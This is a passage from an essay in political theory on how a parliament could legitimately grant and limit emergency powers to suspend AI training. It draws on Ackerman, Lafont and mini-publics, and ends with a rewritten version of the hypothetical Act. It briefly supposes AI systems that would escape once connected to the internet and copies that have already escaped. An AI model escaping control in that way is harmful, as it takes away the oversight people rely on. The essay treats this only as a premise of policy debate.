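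He also closes a loophole in the invented Act, under which the minister could let an order lapse on day 30 and sign a new one on day 31 for the same failed test. In Ackerman's plan, the majority needed for a new emergency falls back only gradually after an old one ends, so restarting is no easier than continuing.

Ackerman himself raises the objection that officials who have a convenient emergency law will use it for lesser crises. Tribe and Gudridge's *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), published in the same journal, makes a longer case against him. Ackerman does not insist on the exact numbers, and wrote in a shorter version for The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

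The plan fits an AI emergency less well than a terrorist one. Ackerman assumed that the danger would not threaten the country's existence and that the need for reassurance would fade. After an AI capability jump, the fear might fade while the danger stayed the same or grew. At the six-month vote, the companies could end the suspension by winning over only 81 of the 400 members, even if the system would still escape once connected to the internet.

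One remedy would be to return to a simple majority whenever the system failed a new test in front of outside engineers and an opposition-led committee confirmed the result. Without a newly confirmed failure, the minister would need wide agreement to extend a suspension. If the vote fell short, training would resume.

### Matching the scrutiny to the power

Lafont answered the complaint that almost no law would pass her test by asking for more public attention when more is at stake. A legislature could write this into its rules, so that officials wouldn't decide case by case which plans deserved a debate.

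| Power over AI | If it is a mistake | What should happen before anyone may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a company report a failed test or hold training for three days | Small losses | Parliament publishes and debates the law |
| Suspend training for 30 days | Serious losses, mostly temporary | Hearings, a separate recorded vote and a mini-public's report |
| Continue a suspension for months | Jobs and companies may disappear | The same, plus rising majorities during the emergency |
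| Destroy systems or ban a kind of AI permanently | Nobody may be able to undo it | Wide public debate and two votes with an election between them |

The last requirement already exists in Sweden, where parliament can change the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. This gives parties and reporters a reason to discuss the text and gives opponents time to organize, though it doesn't make voters study it. The process is far too slow for a sudden emergency, so a government that needed to stop a system would have to suspend it and store it securely until the process ended. It would need a separate power to delete copies that had already escaped.

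Any power the law doesn't list should fall into the strictest category, since officials would otherwise be tempted to avoid the rules by renaming a listed power.

The recorded vote in the second row should cover the suspension power alone, unlike the votes that renewed the Coronavirus Act's powers as a package. A separate vote gives the opposition something to campaign on and takes parliament perhaps an hour, but it doesn't ensure that members have read the text.

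A mini-public would be most useful for judging how many needless suspensions to accept. Its members could hear from the institute, the companies, patients and people who fear a loss of control over AI. Parliament could treat their answer as advice, or follow an arrangement that Ovadya and colleagues describe, in which the citizens' decision takes effect unless the authority overrules it by a procedure fixed in advance. The authority should be able to overrule the decision, because a hundred people chosen by lot can be wrong and voters can't remove them. But it should have to give written reasons, since the Belgian experiment suggests that ignoring a mini-public can do more harm than never convening one.

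Supporters of each view would judge the standards differently:

| Standard | Minimalist | Trustee | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and a separate recorded vote | More than enough | Enough, if members ask about false alarms | Makes reasons available, but few citizens weigh them |
| A mini-public's approval | Harmless if parliament still decides | Useful advice | Nearly enough for Fishkin, only a start for Lafont |
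| A sunset clause | Welcome, because it lets a new majority drop the power | Welcome | Useful if the renewal gets real attention |
| Rising majorities for renewal | Welcome as a guard against entrenched power | Risky, because a minority can overrule good judgment | Welcome, but too late to replace debate beforehand |
| Two votes with an election between | Welcome | Slow but acceptable | The best chance of a wide public argument |

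No single standard would satisfy everyone. For a 30-day suspension, an election alone is too little, because parliament would not learn from it how many false alarms people would accept, and would hear mostly from the companies on that question. Requiring most voters to understand the Act is too much, since almost no law could pass and the country might have no plan when it needed one. Hearings, a recorded vote, a mini-public on the value judgment and an end date require little by comparison. They are adequate because the power is brief and reversible, and they would not be enough to justify a permanent ban.

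The mini-public doesn't replace members of parliament, but they can learn from it what people without lobbyists think after hearing the evidence, which latent opinion alone can't show them. This would be useful even if, as a trustee theorist might object, members can weigh D against L as well as a hundred strangers can.

A stronger objection from supporters of immediate action is that a capability jump could come while the hundred citizens were still meeting. Parliament could pass the Act at once with a one-year limit and convene the mini-public before renewal. The country would then have a power the public had not examined, but only for a year. Governments have often extended temporary powers out of habit, so the Act should expire automatically after the first year if the mini-public has not reported.

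### The Act, rewritten

With these changes, the AI Training Suspension Act would work as follows:

1. Parliament publishes the bill with an estimate of the false alarms to expect and the likely losses at home and abroad. It holds hearings and takes a separate recorded vote on the suspension power.
2. The Act lapses after one year unless a mini-public has reported on how many needless suspensions to accept and parliament has voted again. Later renewals last up to five years, and an ordinary majority can repeal the Act after a two-week wait.
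3. If a system fails the test, the minister may hold training for three days while the institute tests it again. The institute informs the opposition leader and other governments.
4. If the system fails again, she may suspend training for up to 30 days and must publish her reasons. If it passes, the hold ends.
5. Parliament can extend the suspension for two months at a time, with rising majorities unless the system fails a new test before witnesses.
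6. The minister can't start a new suspension on the same evidence, or use another law to get around the limits.
7. When it ends, an opposition-led committee has a year to publish a report.

Under these rules, the second test might miss a real danger, and the witnesses might leak the institute's methods. A minister who obeyed every limit might have to let training resume while she still believed the system was dangerous. Someone who thought the loss could be unlimited would want fewer checks, and someone who feared the government more than AI would want no suspension power at all.

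Simmons would still say that most citizens never consented, and Lafont that the public debate had hardly begun. But if the charity's director asked why she had to wait for the next system, the minister could give her more than the date of the next election: the two test results, the number of needless suspensions the mini-public had been willing to accept, how each member of parliament had voted, and the date the order would end.
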